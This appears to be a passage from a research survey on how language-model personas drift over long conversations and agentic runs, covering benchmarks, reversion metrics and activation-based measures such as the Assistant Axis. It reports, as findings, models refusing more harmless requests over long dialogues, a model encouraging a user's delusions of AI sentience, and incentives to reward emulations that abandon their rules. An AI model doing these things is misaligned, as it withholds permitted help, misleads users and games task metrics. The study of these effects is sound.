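The most effective message told the student which behaviors to show more or less of in the current situation. This suggests that the models had trouble inferring how the persona would behave at that point in the conversation, even with its full text available. The comparison isn't entirely fair, though, because the model that wrote these instructions saw the same 18 symptom items that the judges scored, so it was in effect telling the student how to score well.

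Some of the decline could again come from the students having fewer occasions to show their symptoms, but probably not all of it, because students who received the targeted instructions still found ways to show them late in the conversation. The judges were models, and no human raters checked them. The scores also measure consistency with turn 4, not fidelity.

Leins and colleagues left out students with mild symptoms or none because earlier work had found that they barely drifted. How fast a character fades therefore seems to depend on how unusual it is for a model. Lin and colleagues similarly found that, in speech, models best maintained happy and neutral tones and North American accents, which most of their models used by default.

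### Longer stories

Role-playing benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 extend to about 100 turns, and some draw on whole series of books. Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that models got worse on knowledge, style and staying in character over dialogues of more than 100 rounds. People's replies don't seem to decline in the same way. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues* (2025), human raters' scores for human-written replies rose slightly as the conversations went on, while their scores for the models' replies fell.

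*Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?* (Ma, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested models as narrators of 100 interactive stories built from film synopses. Another model, acting as the player, controlled a character who tried to skip ahead or contradict the plot. A run ended at the first confirmed conflict between the narrator's text and an established fact, a rule of the plot or the player's action. GPT-5.2 did best, but only 42% of its runs were still going after 20 turns.

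That figure measures whether a whole run stays free of conflicts for 20 turns, so it can't be compared directly with the 90% averages in Zhu and Yuan's test. If the chance of a conflict were the same at every turn, a model that survived 20 turns 42% of the time would be getting $0.42^{1/20}$, or about 96%, of turns right, and only about 1% of its runs would reach turn 100 without a conflict. By the same arithmetic, an Okerlund emulation that ran her shuffled-label control after 96% of its results would have a good average but a 56% chance of skipping the control at least once in 20 results, and one unchecked result could misdirect everything that follows.

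The narrator in these stories had an opponent and a plot to protect, so the 42% doesn't measure how fast a character fades. *RoleBreak* (2026) applies similar pressure to spoken role-play, using probes that depend on what happened earlier in the conversation. One of its conversations runs 35 turns.

A character can also change over a long history, so the model has to match the right version. *PHASE-Tree* (2026) introduces a benchmark that includes dialogue from *Friends*, *The Office*, *Star Trek* and the Harry Potter books, where relationships change across seasons or volumes. The model has to write a character's next line as the character would speak it at that point in the story. A model that always matched the first book would be consistent, but it would become less accurate as the character changed. The benchmark tests whether a model can represent a character's development from a supplied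 history, not whether it can stay in character through a long run of its own.

### Whether some traits fade faster

The evidence that different traits fade at different speeds is weak. Luz de Araujo and colleagues made the most direct comparison, and all three of their measures declined. In the role-play dialogues that people rated, the models began with an advantage in using knowledge and gradually lost it. When Lin and colleagues asked models to express sadness or anger, the emotion tended to fade from their wording and voices together.

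Zhu and Yuan's models were best at retaining facts and worst at conditional rules of the form "if this happens, do that". This holds in both versions of their figures, but the averages cover all turns, so they show how difficult each type was more than how quickly it faded.

None of these studies tracks a character's values separately. The closest evidence comes from the questionnaires used by Choi and colleagues, which cover motivation and emotion as well as personality. Across the nine models combined, 42% of the personality results showed no significant change, compared with 22% of the motivation results. But those models had no personas to keep, and the percentages don't measure how fast anything changed, so they don't show that a simulated researcher's motives fade twice as fast as her temperament.

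### From invented characters to a real researcher

In these experiments, no model simulated a particular living person, so the persona of a real researcher could fade faster or slower than these characters did.

Okerlund's emulation might drift more slowly than that of a restless student who interrupts people, because a researcher is already much closer to the default assistant. Or the drift might only look slower, because a judge would find it hard to tell Okerlund from a competent assistant once her few unusual habits had gone. But the emulation could instead drift faster, because a model learns much less about an obscure scientist than about Harry Potter in pre-training.

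Some of her habits may also last longer than others. Zhu and Yuan's models kept facts best and conditional rules worst. Her 20% credence is a fact, while her rule about failed replications is conditional. An emulation might well still report the 20% correctly when asked, while making a fourth attempt at a result that Okerlund would have given up on.

The 72% loss over 28 turns therefore shows only that current models can lose most of a character's visible behavior in 14 replies, with the whole specification still in the context. It is not an estimate of how much she would lose.

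## What a fading persona gives way to

An Okerlund emulation that stops sounding like Okerlund might start to sound like a polite AI assistant, a different scientist or an exaggerated version of her. *Reversion* is drift toward the default assistant's behavior. It's a relatively mild failure, because a reverted emulation does roughly what the model would have done with no persona, and people already have some idea how far to trust the model in that state.

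### A test for reversion

Showing reversion takes two distances. The distance from the specified character must rise during the run, and the distance from the same model with no persona must fall:

$$d(x_t, c) > d(x_0, c) \quad\text{and}\quad d(x_t, b) < d(x_0, b)$$

Here $x_t$ is the emulation's behavior at turn $t$, $c$ is the character's behavior, $b$ is the model's behavior without a persona, and $d$ is any measure of distance.

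The table gives invented scores from 1 to 5 on the Big Five traits, in the order openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Each distance is the average difference per trait. The character scores 4, 5, 2, 2 and 3, and the model without a persona scores 4, 5, 4, 5 and 1.

| Emulation | Scores | Distance from character | Distance from no-persona model | $\alpha$ | $\delta$ |
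|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 4, 5, 2, 2, 3 | 0 | 1.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Later, if it softens | 4, 5, 3, 4, 2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.59 | 0.08 |
| Later, if it becomes a caricature | 4, 3, 1, 1, 3 | 0.8 | 2.2 | −0.29 | 0.52 |
| Later, if it becomes a salesman | 2, 3, 5, 4, 1 | 2.2 | 1.2 | 0.94 | 0.76 |

The softened emulation and the caricature are equally far from the character, so a study that measured only this distance would find the same drift in both, even though the caricature has moved away from the default assistant.

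The salesman passes the test without having become the assistant. He is a little closer to the no-persona model than the character was, but he is careless and incurious, and the assistant is neither. The last two columns catch this. They adapt a calculation from Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, who use it to measure how far one model moves toward another. With the character at one end of a line and the no-persona model at the other, the calculation splits the emulation's movement into a part along the line, $\alpha$, and a part off it, $\delta$:

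$$\alpha = \frac{(x_t - c)\cdot(b - c)}{\lVert b - c\rVert^2}, \qquad \delta = \frac{\lVert (x_t - c) - \alpha\,(b - c)\rVert}{\lVert b - c\rVert}$$

An $\alpha$ of 0 means no movement toward the no-persona model, and an $\alpha$ of 1 means movement all the way to it. Clean reversion has a high $\alpha$ and a low $\delta$.

The second distance can also shrink because the no-persona model has changed, for example if its score on a test falls from 40% to 32% while the emulation's score stays at 30%.

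### Eight characters over a hundred rounds

Luz de Araujo and colleagues measured both distances. They tested seven models from 2025: a smaller and a larger version of Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Llama-Nemotron, plus Gemini 2.5 Flash. They had each model play the eight fictional characters and also respond with no persona.

The researchers used two kinds of dialogue, each with 102 user messages. One was an interview, with questions such as "What does success mean to you?" The other was a series of requests that real people had sent to chatbots, such as for shortbread recipes or travel plans. The researchers ran every combination twice, with the messages in a different order each time, which made 36 dialogues per model. They fixed the user's messages in advance, so no second chatbot could make the model drift, as might have happened in the studies by Li and Choi.

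The researchers then cut each dialogue at ten evenly spaced points, from an empty history to the full conversation. They added each test question separately to each history, so the questions never became part of the dialogue. To measure personality, they had the model answer 44 open-ended interview questions and a judge model rate the answers on the Big Five. They compared these ratings with a reference profile of the character and with the no-persona model's ratings.

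As the dialogues went on, the models' personalities moved away from the characters' profiles and toward the no-persona model's. Both changes were statistically significant.

The wording of the answers changed in the same way. A pattern-mining program found sets of words that distinguished a character's answers before any dialogue from the no-persona model's. For Gaston, the boastful hunter from *Beauty and the Beast*, these included "Magnificent", and for the no-persona model they included "As an AI". As the dialogues went on, the characters' patterns became rarer and the no-persona patterns more common. When the researchers ran the program again on answers given after the full dialogues, it found 41% fewer distinguishing patterns (95% interval 36.5% to 45.7%). The increase in no-persona patterns is stronger evidence of drift toward the no-persona model, since a character could lose its catchphrases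 by drifting in any direction.

The longest dialogues filled between 9% (Gemini) and 73% (the larger Nemotron) of the context window, so the models still had room for the persona description.

Much of this depends on the judge model. One of the researchers rated 250 items by hand and agreed with the judge overall at a Cohen's kappa of 0.65, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Kappa varied widely by task. It was 0.96 for whether an answer was a refusal, 0.44 for which of two answers to a character-specific question was better, and 0.12 for the same choice on general questions. On the Big Five ratings, judge and human gave the same score 62% of the time and were within one point 88% of the time. Averaging over many answers reduces random errors but not a consistent bias.

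In a regression on three size classes, larger models lost significantly less fidelity to their characters between the first and last rounds on all three measures: ratings of the dialogue itself, personality, and answers to character-specific questions. Even the largest models lost a significant amount, though. Choi and colleagues had earlier found more drift in larger models, but mainly in models with no assigned persona, so the results don't contradict each other.

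Refusal rates only partly fit reversion to the no-persona model. At the start, the characters answered more harmful requests than that model did, but by the end their refusal rate had risen to match it, which fits reversion. However, they also began by refusing more *harmless* requests than the no-persona model, and in the interview dialogues they refused even more of them over time, which doesn't look like reversion. For instance, a model playing the witch Mary Sibley agreed in character to help stage a massacre for a TV show at the start, but refused after 102 rounds.

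### Interviews and errands

Ratings of the characters' replies fell faster when the user made ordinary requests than in the interviews. With requests, ratings were significantly lower than at the start from about round 7 and never recovered. In the interviews, the decline became significant only in the final rounds. The difference remained when the researchers compared dialogues with the same number of tokens.

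Luz de Araujo and colleagues suggest that an interview helps the model stay in its role, while task instructions make it drift. Li's attention-decay account doesn't explain this difference on its own, because the persona description becomes an equally small part of the context in both cases. The model's earlier replies may matter more, since fifty interview questions give it fifty answers in Gaston's voice to continue from, rather than the recipes and itineraries it would have after fifty errands.

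The choice of requests probably added to the effect. The people who wrote them knew they were talking to a chatbot, and some said so. The requests include "Who made you?", "What data can you access?" and a question about how well AI can judge its own success. These are addressed directly to the assistant, unlike an error message from a training script.

Part of the gap may also arise because errands give a character fewer chances to show its style. A shortbread recipe gives Gaston little to boast about, so a judge will give it a low mark for style even if the character is intact. In the other tests, the models answered the same questions after both kinds of dialogue, and the gap mostly disappeared. Answers to character-specific questions got worse after both kinds, with no significant difference between the two, and the distance from the characters' personality profiles was also generally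 similar. However, the models' personalities were closer to the no-persona model's after errands. Errands therefore probably speed up reversion, but by less than the ratings of the dialogues suggest.

An autonomous research run consists almost entirely of tasks. If these results carry over, an emulated researcher would be in the worse of the two conditions from its first tool call, and its output would show few signs that the persona was fading.

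### Better answers from a weaker character

The characters were worse than the no-persona model at following instructions. They scored lower in most rounds on IFBench, which tests precise requirements such as using at least four different coordinating conjunctions. A program marks this test, so the judge's weaknesses don't affect it. The characters also started out behind on general questions, such as converting a number to binary, but improved during the interview dialogues until they matched the no-persona model. However, the judge and the human barely agreed on this measure.

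Staying in character may use up some of the model's ability, or the characters may be bad at these tasks, as a faithful Gaston should be. The data are consistent with both explanations. In either case, a developer who watched only the task scores in those interviews would have seen steady improvement while the persona was disappearing.

On IFBench, the gap between the characters and the no-persona model also closed in long task-oriented dialogues. This happened because the no-persona model got worse, so it is not evidence that the characters reverted to the model's default behavior.

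Playing a careful scientist should lower a model's score less than playing a vain hunter does, and the gap was smaller in larger models. But some of Okerlund's rules would lower her emulation's score by design. An agent that gives up after two failed replications will complete fewer tasks than one that keeps trying until something works. If the people running it reward completed tasks, they will prefer an emulation that has stopped following the rule.

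### The agent that stopped being Paul

In those experiments, the persona description was always in the context. Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, studied what happens when the description is no longer there. The case began with an AI agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 with an invented persona named Paul. The agent received scheduled "heartbeat" messages asking it to check whether anything needed doing. One day its user said hello, and the agent replied as though Paul were somebody else.

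The agent lost its persona because of a fault in the scaffold, which sent the persona description when a session began but left it out whenever the session resumed. The conversation history was still there, so the agent could read everything it had said as Paul. Fraile Navarro first suspected that the repeated heartbeats had worn the persona away, but the agent never failed in 46 tests with the description in place, including a replay of the original conversation.

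He then reproduced the fault deliberately. None of 20 sessions failed when the description was resent at every turn, but 37 of 40 failed without it. A single heartbeat was enough to cause the failure, and more heartbeats didn't raise the rate. However, the agent stayed in character in all 20 sessions when the last exchange before the description vanished was with a person and full of references to Paul. Putting the description back restored Paul every time.

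Most of the agents that had lost the Paul persona called themselves Claude when asked. This is a clear case of reversion, though not quite to a bare model, because the scaffold's own system prompt remained.

The failure was also easy to miss. When the user didn't address the agent by name, all ten agents without the description replied normally, and all ten then identified themselves as Claude when asked who was speaking. In another experiment, 18 agents had gone back to normal conversation after the user corrected them. Only one still spoke as Paul when asked, compared with 17 of 17 whose description had stayed in place. (Fraile Navarro devised this way of scoring after raters disagreed about the original categories, which gave 0 of 18 and 15 of 17.)

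An Okerlund emulation could fail in the same way. It might write "Okerlund would want a control here" and then not run one, because it has become an assistant that knows about her and no longer simulates her. All of these tests used one model and one persona. They also tested the persona's name more than its judgments, and an agent might keep calling itself Okerlund long after it had stopped deciding as she would.

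### Attractor states

The default assistant drifts too. When two models talk with no human involved, their conversations tend to settle into recurrent patterns, which researchers call *attractor states*. The best-known example is the "spiritual bliss" that Anthropic reported in 2025. According to Ko and Geiping, copies of Claude Opus 4 left to talk to each other moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to near-wordless symbols in more than 90% of conversations.

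Ko and Geiping looked for such patterns in debates, most of them 20 turns long, on 20 controversial topics. The models, mainly small ones from 2024 and 2025, had a side to argue but no character to play. They converted each reply into an embedding and tested whether, when a model debated a copy of itself, its final replies across all topics fell in a region of their own.

It concludes that they did, but one of its main statistics can't support that. The statistic divides the average squared distance between two models' endpoints by the spread of one model's own endpoints, and the study treats any value above 1 as a sign of separation. The value can never be below 1. For models $A$ and $B$ with spreads $W_A$ and $W_B$ and average endpoints $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$,

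$$\frac{d^2(A,B)}{W_A} = 1 + \frac{W_B}{W_A} + \frac{\lVert \mu_A - \mu_B\rVert^2}{W_A}$$

so two models with identical endpoints would score 2. Other checks give weaker support. Endpoints clustered slightly by model (a silhouette score of 0.07, where 1 is perfect clustering) and not by topic (−0.03), and repeated runs of the same debate ended in similar places.

The changes in style are clearer. Between the first and last few turns, a judge model's average score for agreement rose from 0.28 to 0.69 on a scale from −1 to 1. Hedging fell from 0.39 to 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. The models appealed less to evidence and logic and more to feeling. They also developed their own habits. GPT-4o mini began exchanging compliments with its partner about their commitment, Nemotron repeated slogans, and Claude Haiku increasingly commented on the conversation itself.

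These patterns only partly resemble the default assistant. The agreement and praise look like assistant habits that two copies of a model have amplified in each other. But an assistant answering a person's first question hedges and gives reasons, and it doesn't thank the user for eight turns in a row. Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) compared the two more directly in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*. They gave models surveys about the nature of the world, first with an empty context and then after a 60-message conversation between two copies of the model. Several models besides Claude reached the spiritual pattern. The conversations consistently shifted the survey answers, so a model in an attractor state has moved away from its own default.

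When debaters were told to hold an opinion, Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to soften toward neutral whichever side they had been given, while Grok stayed firm. Without an assigned side, the models settled at different levels of support, and Claude Haiku ended up below the midpoint. So an emulation whose credence drifts toward 50% is reverting to the model's default only if that default is 50%.

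A research agent working alone is less exposed to these loops, since its tool results come from outside the model and don't usually contain praise. The risk is probably higher when an agent mostly rereads its own notes or works with copies of itself. Long coding sessions may also pull a model away from the assistant's usual register. A sensible test would compare an emulation with two versions of the no-persona model, one with an empty context and one that has done the same work.

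### Which of Okerlund's traits are diagnostic

Reversion to the default assistant is visible only in traits on which the assistant and Okerlund differ. Both would admit uncertainty about a surprising result, so an emulation that still does so at step 400 could still be simulating Okerlund or could have reverted.

The specification must also have changed the trait to begin with. When Lopez-Sola and colleagues told models "You are a philosopher", the models' scores didn't change on any of the four scales measuring basic beliefs about whether the world is good, safe, enticing and alive. The eight models' average was below the human average on all four. If Okerlund has an ordinary human outlook and her emulation describes the world bleakly at step 400, it may have been doing so since step 1.

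The no-persona model's behavior is easy to measure by giving it the same tasks. Suppose the results were as follows:

| Behavior | Okerlund | No-persona model | Ratio if the emulation does it | Ratio if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admits uncertainty about a surprising result | 95% | 95% | 1 | 1 |
| Runs the shuffled-label control unasked | 98% | 60% | 1.6 | 20 |
| Drops a line of work after two failed replications | 95% | 10% | 9.5 | 18 |
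| Gives her reason for distrusting the benchmark | 90% | 15% | 6 | 8.5 |
| Writes in short declarative sentences | 95% | 30% | 3.2 | 14 |

The percentages are invented. The fourth column shows how many times more likely Okerlund is than the no-persona model to exhibit the behavior, and the last column shows how many times more likely the no-persona model is than Okerlund not to exhibit it.

The control shows why evidence that the persona has survived and evidence that it has been lost need separate treatment. Many competent assistants would run a control, so running one is weak evidence that the persona is intact. Okerlund almost never skips it, so a single omission is strong evidence that something has gone wrong. Dropping a line of work after two failures is informative whether or not the emulation does it, because an assistant trained to finish tasks would probably try again. Criticism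 of the benchmark is diagnostic only if the emulation gives her specific reason, that a program can pass without reading the questions, because any assistant can say that benchmarks have limitations.

The simulated person's 20% credence in a claim can help detect reversion only if the model without a persona gives a different figure. If the no-persona figure is 50%, an emulation that has moved from 20% to 35% with no new evidence is halfway to it, while one that has moved to 5% has drifted in the opposite direction.

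The ratios compare Okerlund with only one alternative. An emulation that makes a third attempt at a failed replication may have reverted, or it may have lost count. Asking a copy of the run how many attempts have failed would help show which happened. If the copy answers "two", states Okerlund's rule correctly and would still try again, poor memory isn't the explanation.

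## Persona directions in a model's activations

All the measures so far depend on what a model writes. Researchers who have a model's parameters can also record its *activations*, the numbers it computes while producing each token. Certain directions in those numbers correspond to traits or roles. Researchers can measure them without asking the model a probe question, so the measurement can't disturb the run. However, the most closely studied direction measures how much the model resembles the default assistant, not how much it differs from Ruth Okerlund.

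### From a trait to a direction

After each layer of a transformer, a token's state is a list of thousands of numbers. Like an embedding, this list is a vector in a high-dimensional space.

In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues described a way to find directions in a model's activations that correspond to character traits. They prompted two small models to display a trait and then to suppress it, as Beckmann and Butlin recount in *Where is the Mind?* (2026). The persona vector is the average activation in the first condition minus the average in the second. The subtraction largely removes whatever the two sets of answers share, such as their topics. Chen and colleagues extracted vectors for evil, sycophancy and hallucination (making things up), and for four milder traits such as humor.

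Adding a persona vector to the activations while the model writes strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait. This is *steering*. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also lists monitoring as a use. For an activation $h$ and a vector $v$, the *projection*

$$p = \frac{h \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

shows how far the activation extends in the vector's direction, and a scaffold could log it at every step.

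### The Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues applied the same idea to whole characters. They tested Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, and obtained a vector for each of their 275 generic roles as follows:

1. Combine the role's five system prompts with 240 questions, such as how the character views people who take credit for others' work. This gives 1,200 answers.
2. Have a judge model sort the answers into those that fully play the role, those that play it while still identifying as an AI, and those that don't play it. Discard the last group.
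3. Record the activations at a middle layer and average them over all the tokens of the remaining answers. The researchers did this separately for full and partial role-play, so one role could produce two vectors.
4. Ask the same questions with no role assigned, to get the default assistant's average activation.

This produced between 377 and 463 role vectors per model. The researchers then found the vectors' *principal components*. The first is the direction along which the vectors vary most, and each later one is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the earlier ones. Only 4 components accounted for 70% of the variance in Gemma, 8 in Qwen and 19 in Llama, whereas it would take hundreds to describe the roles if they differed in hundreds of unrelated ways. Lu and colleagues call the result a "persona space".

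The components of persona space explained only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations in responses to a sample of real chats. Much of the rest probably reflects the content and syntax of the responses.

The first component had ghosts and bards at one end and reviewers and consultants at the other. Two models' activations aren't directly comparable, so Lu and colleagues compared the roles' positions along each model's first component, which had a correlation above 0.92 for every pair of models. The default assistant was almost at one end of this component and nearer the middle of the others.

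The researchers then defined the *Assistant Axis* as a difference of means:

$$v = \bar{a} - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i$$

Here $\bar{a}$ is the default assistant's average activation and the $r_i$ are the $N$ vectors for fully played roles. The axis points in nearly the same direction as the first component, but Lu and colleagues recommend using the axis because the first component might measure something else in another model.

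Part of the axis seems to come from pre-training. Steering two purely pre-trained models toward the assistant's end made them more often describe themselves as helpful professionals, such as therapists and consultants. Post-training presumably added other associations, such as being an AI.

### Why researchers are hard to place

Researcher was one of the 50 roles near the assistant's end of the axis, and models playing these roles usually still called themselves an AI. A model playing a generic researcher would therefore move very little along the axis if it reverted to the assistant, while one playing a pirate would move along most of it. The researcher's reversion might be too small to distinguish from ordinary variation.

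Steering away from the assistant made the models more likely to take on these roles fully, but they invented the people they played. Qwen, playing a debugger, gave its name as Qwen without steering, but with steering it called itself Alex Carter and claimed over a decade of experience. A steered model playing an economist claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Gemma mostly took on nonhuman identities, and stronger steering made both Gemma and Llama mystical and theatrical. Steering might therefore stop an Okerlund emulation from introducing itself as an AI without making it any more like Okerlund.

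The main limit of the Assistant Axis is that it reduces a character to one number. The table shows invented positions in a space with only three dimensions, with the Assistant Axis as the first.

| Character | Assistant Axis | Second dimension | Third dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default assistant | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Okerlund | 8 | 3 | −2 |
| Colleague who trusts the benchmark | 8 | −3 | 2 |

Okerlund and her colleague have the same projection on the axis, although they are 7.2 units apart and Okerlund is only 4.1 units from the assistant. An emulation could turn from one researcher into the other without its projection changing. It could also move from Okerlund's position to (10, 3, −2), where it would have the assistant's projection but keep everything else that distinguishes her.

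Other components might separate the two researchers. Gemma's third component, for example, seems to run from solitary intellectual roles, such as archaeologist, to teaching roles. But it has no close counterpart in Qwen or Llama, and it separates kinds of work more than individuals.

*When Cosine Similarity Fails to Reflect Linearly Accessible Structure in Dialogue Models* (2026) gives a rough idea of how many directions a persona takes up. In three families of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, a simple classifier could recover more persona information as it used more directions, up to about ten. Those personas came from a single collection and varied on four predefined attributes, many fewer than a real scientist varies on.

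### Fifteen turns of conversation

Lu and colleagues next used the axis to track the three models' persona during conversations. The models had no system prompt, so the persona was the default assistant. Another model played the user in 100 conversations of each of four kinds: coding help, writing help, something like therapy, and philosophical discussion about AI. Each conversation had up to 15 turns. The researchers averaged the activations over each reply and projected the average onto the axis.

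The models moved slightly but stayed within the assistant's usual range in coding and writing conversations, while therapy and philosophy conversations moved them well away from it. This held for all three models and with three different models playing the user.

Lu and colleagues used embeddings of user messages to predict the position of the model's next reply on the axis. The embeddings explained 53% to 77% of the variation in position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. They conclude that position depends mostly on the latest message and much less on where the model was before. If so, drift along this axis doesn't build up gradually. A therapy conversation ends far from the assistant end of the axis because its last messages are emotional, and a coding question at that point should bring the model most of the way back.

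The two figures aren't enough to establish this. A message from a therapy conversation is recognizable as one, so it would predict a position far from the assistant even if the model had taken ten turns to get there. Lu and colleagues note that each message depends on the conversation before it. A steady drift could also produce the low figure for movement, because if every turn moved the model by the same amount, there would be no variation in movement for the messages to explain. A better test would be to send the same message after one turn and after fifteen, and compare the positions of the replies.

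In a small experiment, Beckmann and Butlin found that the values a model had stored from its earlier replies affected how it later described itself. A model stores intermediate results for each token it processes, and its attention heads use them when it generates later tokens. The researchers took a conversation in which Qwen 3 32B had come to speak as a conscious being and shifted these stored values toward the assistant by about 15%. They did this only at the model's own earlier replies and left the text unchanged. They then asked "who are you?" ten times. Without the shift, the model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time, and with it, the model called itself a language model every time.

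This suggests that a model's current character comes partly from the internal values stored for its earlier replies. The experiment is preliminary and used one conversation. It shows that editing these values can change the character, but not how much they normally contribute, because editing them for every earlier reply might act as ordinary steering.

In an autonomous run, the latest message is usually a tool result, and many tool results resemble the technical questions and bounded tasks that kept Lu's models near the assistant. If the latest message has the most influence on a model's position, an emulated researcher would stay near the assistant's end. Its own earlier replies would help keep it there if they matter too. But fifteen turns is a short conversation, and Ding and colleagues found that some models drifted from the assistant's identity and register in much longer coding sessions.

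### A model playing someone else

Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, tracked Qwen 3.5 9B as it simulated a human user. They had the model read 720 real dialogues and reflect on each from the user's perspective and from the assistant's. The average difference in activations between the two gave them a "user role" direction, which pointed away from most assistant traits, such as being cooperative.

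In 100 simulated conversations of 20 to 40 messages, the projection of the model's activations onto this direction fell over the conversation for all four descriptions the model was given. This decline appears to be reversion, measured in the activations.

However, the projection is a poor measure of how closely the model imitates a particular person. It averaged −1.69 when the model was given only the user's goal and −1.78 when it was given a full profile, so the more detailed description made the activation less like that of a generic user. Jeong and colleagues suggest that instructions on how to write may suppress the general signal. In separate math-tutoring simulations, a higher projection correlated moderately with similarity to the real students' conversations (0.43, or 0.31 after controlling for length).

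### Activation capping

Lu and colleagues also used the Assistant Axis to keep a model in character as the assistant. Their method, *activation capping*, changes an activation only when its projection falls below a threshold $\tau$:

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\, 0)$$

Here $v$ has length 1 and $\langle h, v\rangle$ is the projection of $h$ onto $v$. Suppose $\tau$ is 10. If the projection is 12, the minimum is 0 and $h$ stays the same. If the projection is 8, the minimum is −2, so the method adds $2v$ and raises the projection to 10. The researchers set $\tau$ near the default assistant's average projection and applied the cap at every token, in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

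Capping worked as intended. In one conversation, a user became convinced that they were developing a new theory of AI sentience. Qwen encouraged the user, but hedged when the cap was applied. The cap had little effect on scores in four tests of instruction following, knowledge, math and emotional intelligence, but none of them required the model to play a particular person.

The same method could harm an emulation, though this is an inference from the formula, not a result from the study. If Okerlund's normal projection is 8, the cap would raise the projection of every faithful token to 10, as if it had drifted. Her other coordinates would stay the same at that layer, so some of her character might survive. But the model would compute its next words from a state more like the assistant than she is. The effect would probably be largest when the emulation sounded most like a particular person,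 because requests for a specific author's voice were among the messages that moved Lu's models away from the assistant.

Lu and colleagues note that replacing the minimum in the formula with a maximum turns the cap from a floor into a ceiling. A ceiling at the emulation's own early projection would stop it from moving toward the assistant, but would not stop Okerlund from turning into her colleague.

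Results from Jeong and colleagues also suggest that steering a model *away* from the assistant can make a simulated person less distinct. In the tutoring simulations, steering toward the user direction slightly improved similarity to the real students when the model had no profile of them, from 2.61 to 2.73 on a five-point scale. When the model had a profile of the student's writing style, the strongest steering lowered similarity from 3.49 to 3.20. It also exaggerated the traits of a generic struggling student, with the simulated students expressing doubt in 57% of their messages, compared with 34% for the real ones. The steering was the same for every student, so it probably obscured some of the differences between them.

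### Directions for particular people

Instead of using a general axis, one can try to extract a direction for a named person. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) did this in Llama 3.1 8B for public figures including Alan Turing, Marie Curie, Albert Einstein and Stephen Hawking. A judge model rated how well the answers expressed the target person or trait, from 0 to 100. For public figures, steering scored 51.4, while prompting the model to be the person scored 89.1. For personality traits, steering did slightly better than prompting, with 90.8 against 87.9.

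Bas and Novak's explanation is that steering can strengthen a disposition but can't supply knowledge, such as the facts of Curie's life. The steering may also have been too strong. Across all their tests, steered answers scored 49 for coherence, compared with about 88 for prompted ones. Each vector came from only 200 examples, and they found that vectors built from more examples tolerated stronger steering. The experiment suggests that one vector is a bad substitute for a description, though it doesn't rule out a good direction for Curie. Okerlund would be even harder to simulate by steering, because the model knows nothing about her.

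*FleetPilot* (2026) builds many directions from a user's past exchanges, rather than one direction per person, and retrieves the ones that suit the current request. Its aim is to personalize answers for the user, not to simulate the user over a long run. But the approach suits a scientist's habits, since Okerlund's response to a failed replication and her tone with a student need not lie along the same direction.

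### What the model represents as true

Activations can also show whether a model has taken on a person's beliefs or is only repeating them. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) studied models playing ten historical figures, including Charles Darwin, and five generic characters from past eras. They trained a *truth probe*, a classifier that uses a model's activations to score whether a statement is true. (Unlike the probes described earlier, it doesn't involve asking the model a question.) They then used the probe to score false statements that the character would have believed, such as that a luminiferous aether transmits light waves.

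Fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on 300 answers in character raised the truth score of the character's false beliefs by only 0.05, on a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. The model spoke convincingly as Darwin, but its activations still represented his errors as false. Consistent with this, it defended the character's false beliefs 14% of the time when told that many experts disagreed. A more intensive form of character training raised the truth score by 0.12 and the defense rate to 62%.

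Prompting also left the model's representation of truth mostly intact. Beckmann and Butlin take such results to mean that Darwin is a shallow role on top of a deeper persona, usually the assistant. This would be a problem for emulation because it would keep Okerlund from entirely replacing the assistant, as the persona selection account would otherwise allow. An emulation could give her 20% credence when asked but still plan its experiments around the model's own estimate. A truth probe couldn't confirm this directly, since it classifies statements as true or false and doesn't measure credences.

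### Directions that change their meaning

A direction can only be used to measure change over a long run if it means the same thing at the end as at the start. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found that this isn't always true. They identified a direction in Gemma 3 27B that separated factual from non-factual answers to general questions, then gave the model a conversation about AI consciousness. By the end, the classification of answers on that topic had reversed, with claims to have subjective experience marked as factual and denials as non-factual. Basic science questions were mostly unaffected. Steering along a fixed direction could also have very different effects at different points in a conversation.

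These findings seem to conflict with those on Darwin, but the set-ups differed. Sturgeon and colleagues assigned a character and then tested isolated statements, whereas Lampinen and colleagues tested statements on the topic of a conversation that the model had just processed. A role might change the assistant only superficially at first, then more deeply as the role fills more of the context. This is only a possibility, because the studies also used different models and truth measures.

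Lu and colleagues extracted the Assistant Axis from answers to single questions with short prompts. It may still mean the same thing after 100,000 tokens of research, but someone would have to check, for example by extracting it again from answers given at that point. They tested only open models without reasoning training, none of them at the frontier. People who use a commercial model through its developer's interface usually can't read its activations.

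A researcher with the model's parameters could apply the difference of means to people instead of traits. The model would read Okerlund's interview answers and her colleagues' answers to the same questions, and the direction would be the model's average activation on her answers minus its average activation on theirs. New passages by Okerlund should score higher along this direction than new passages by her colleagues, both in an empty context and late in a run. A direction that passed this test might still mostly reflect her prose style.

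## Tool use and the habits of agentic training

An emulated researcher would spend most of its run calling tools, which developers train models to do well. This training affects the actions a model chooses as well as how it talks, so it could weaken parts of Okerlund's character that don't show up in conversation.

### What the training rewards

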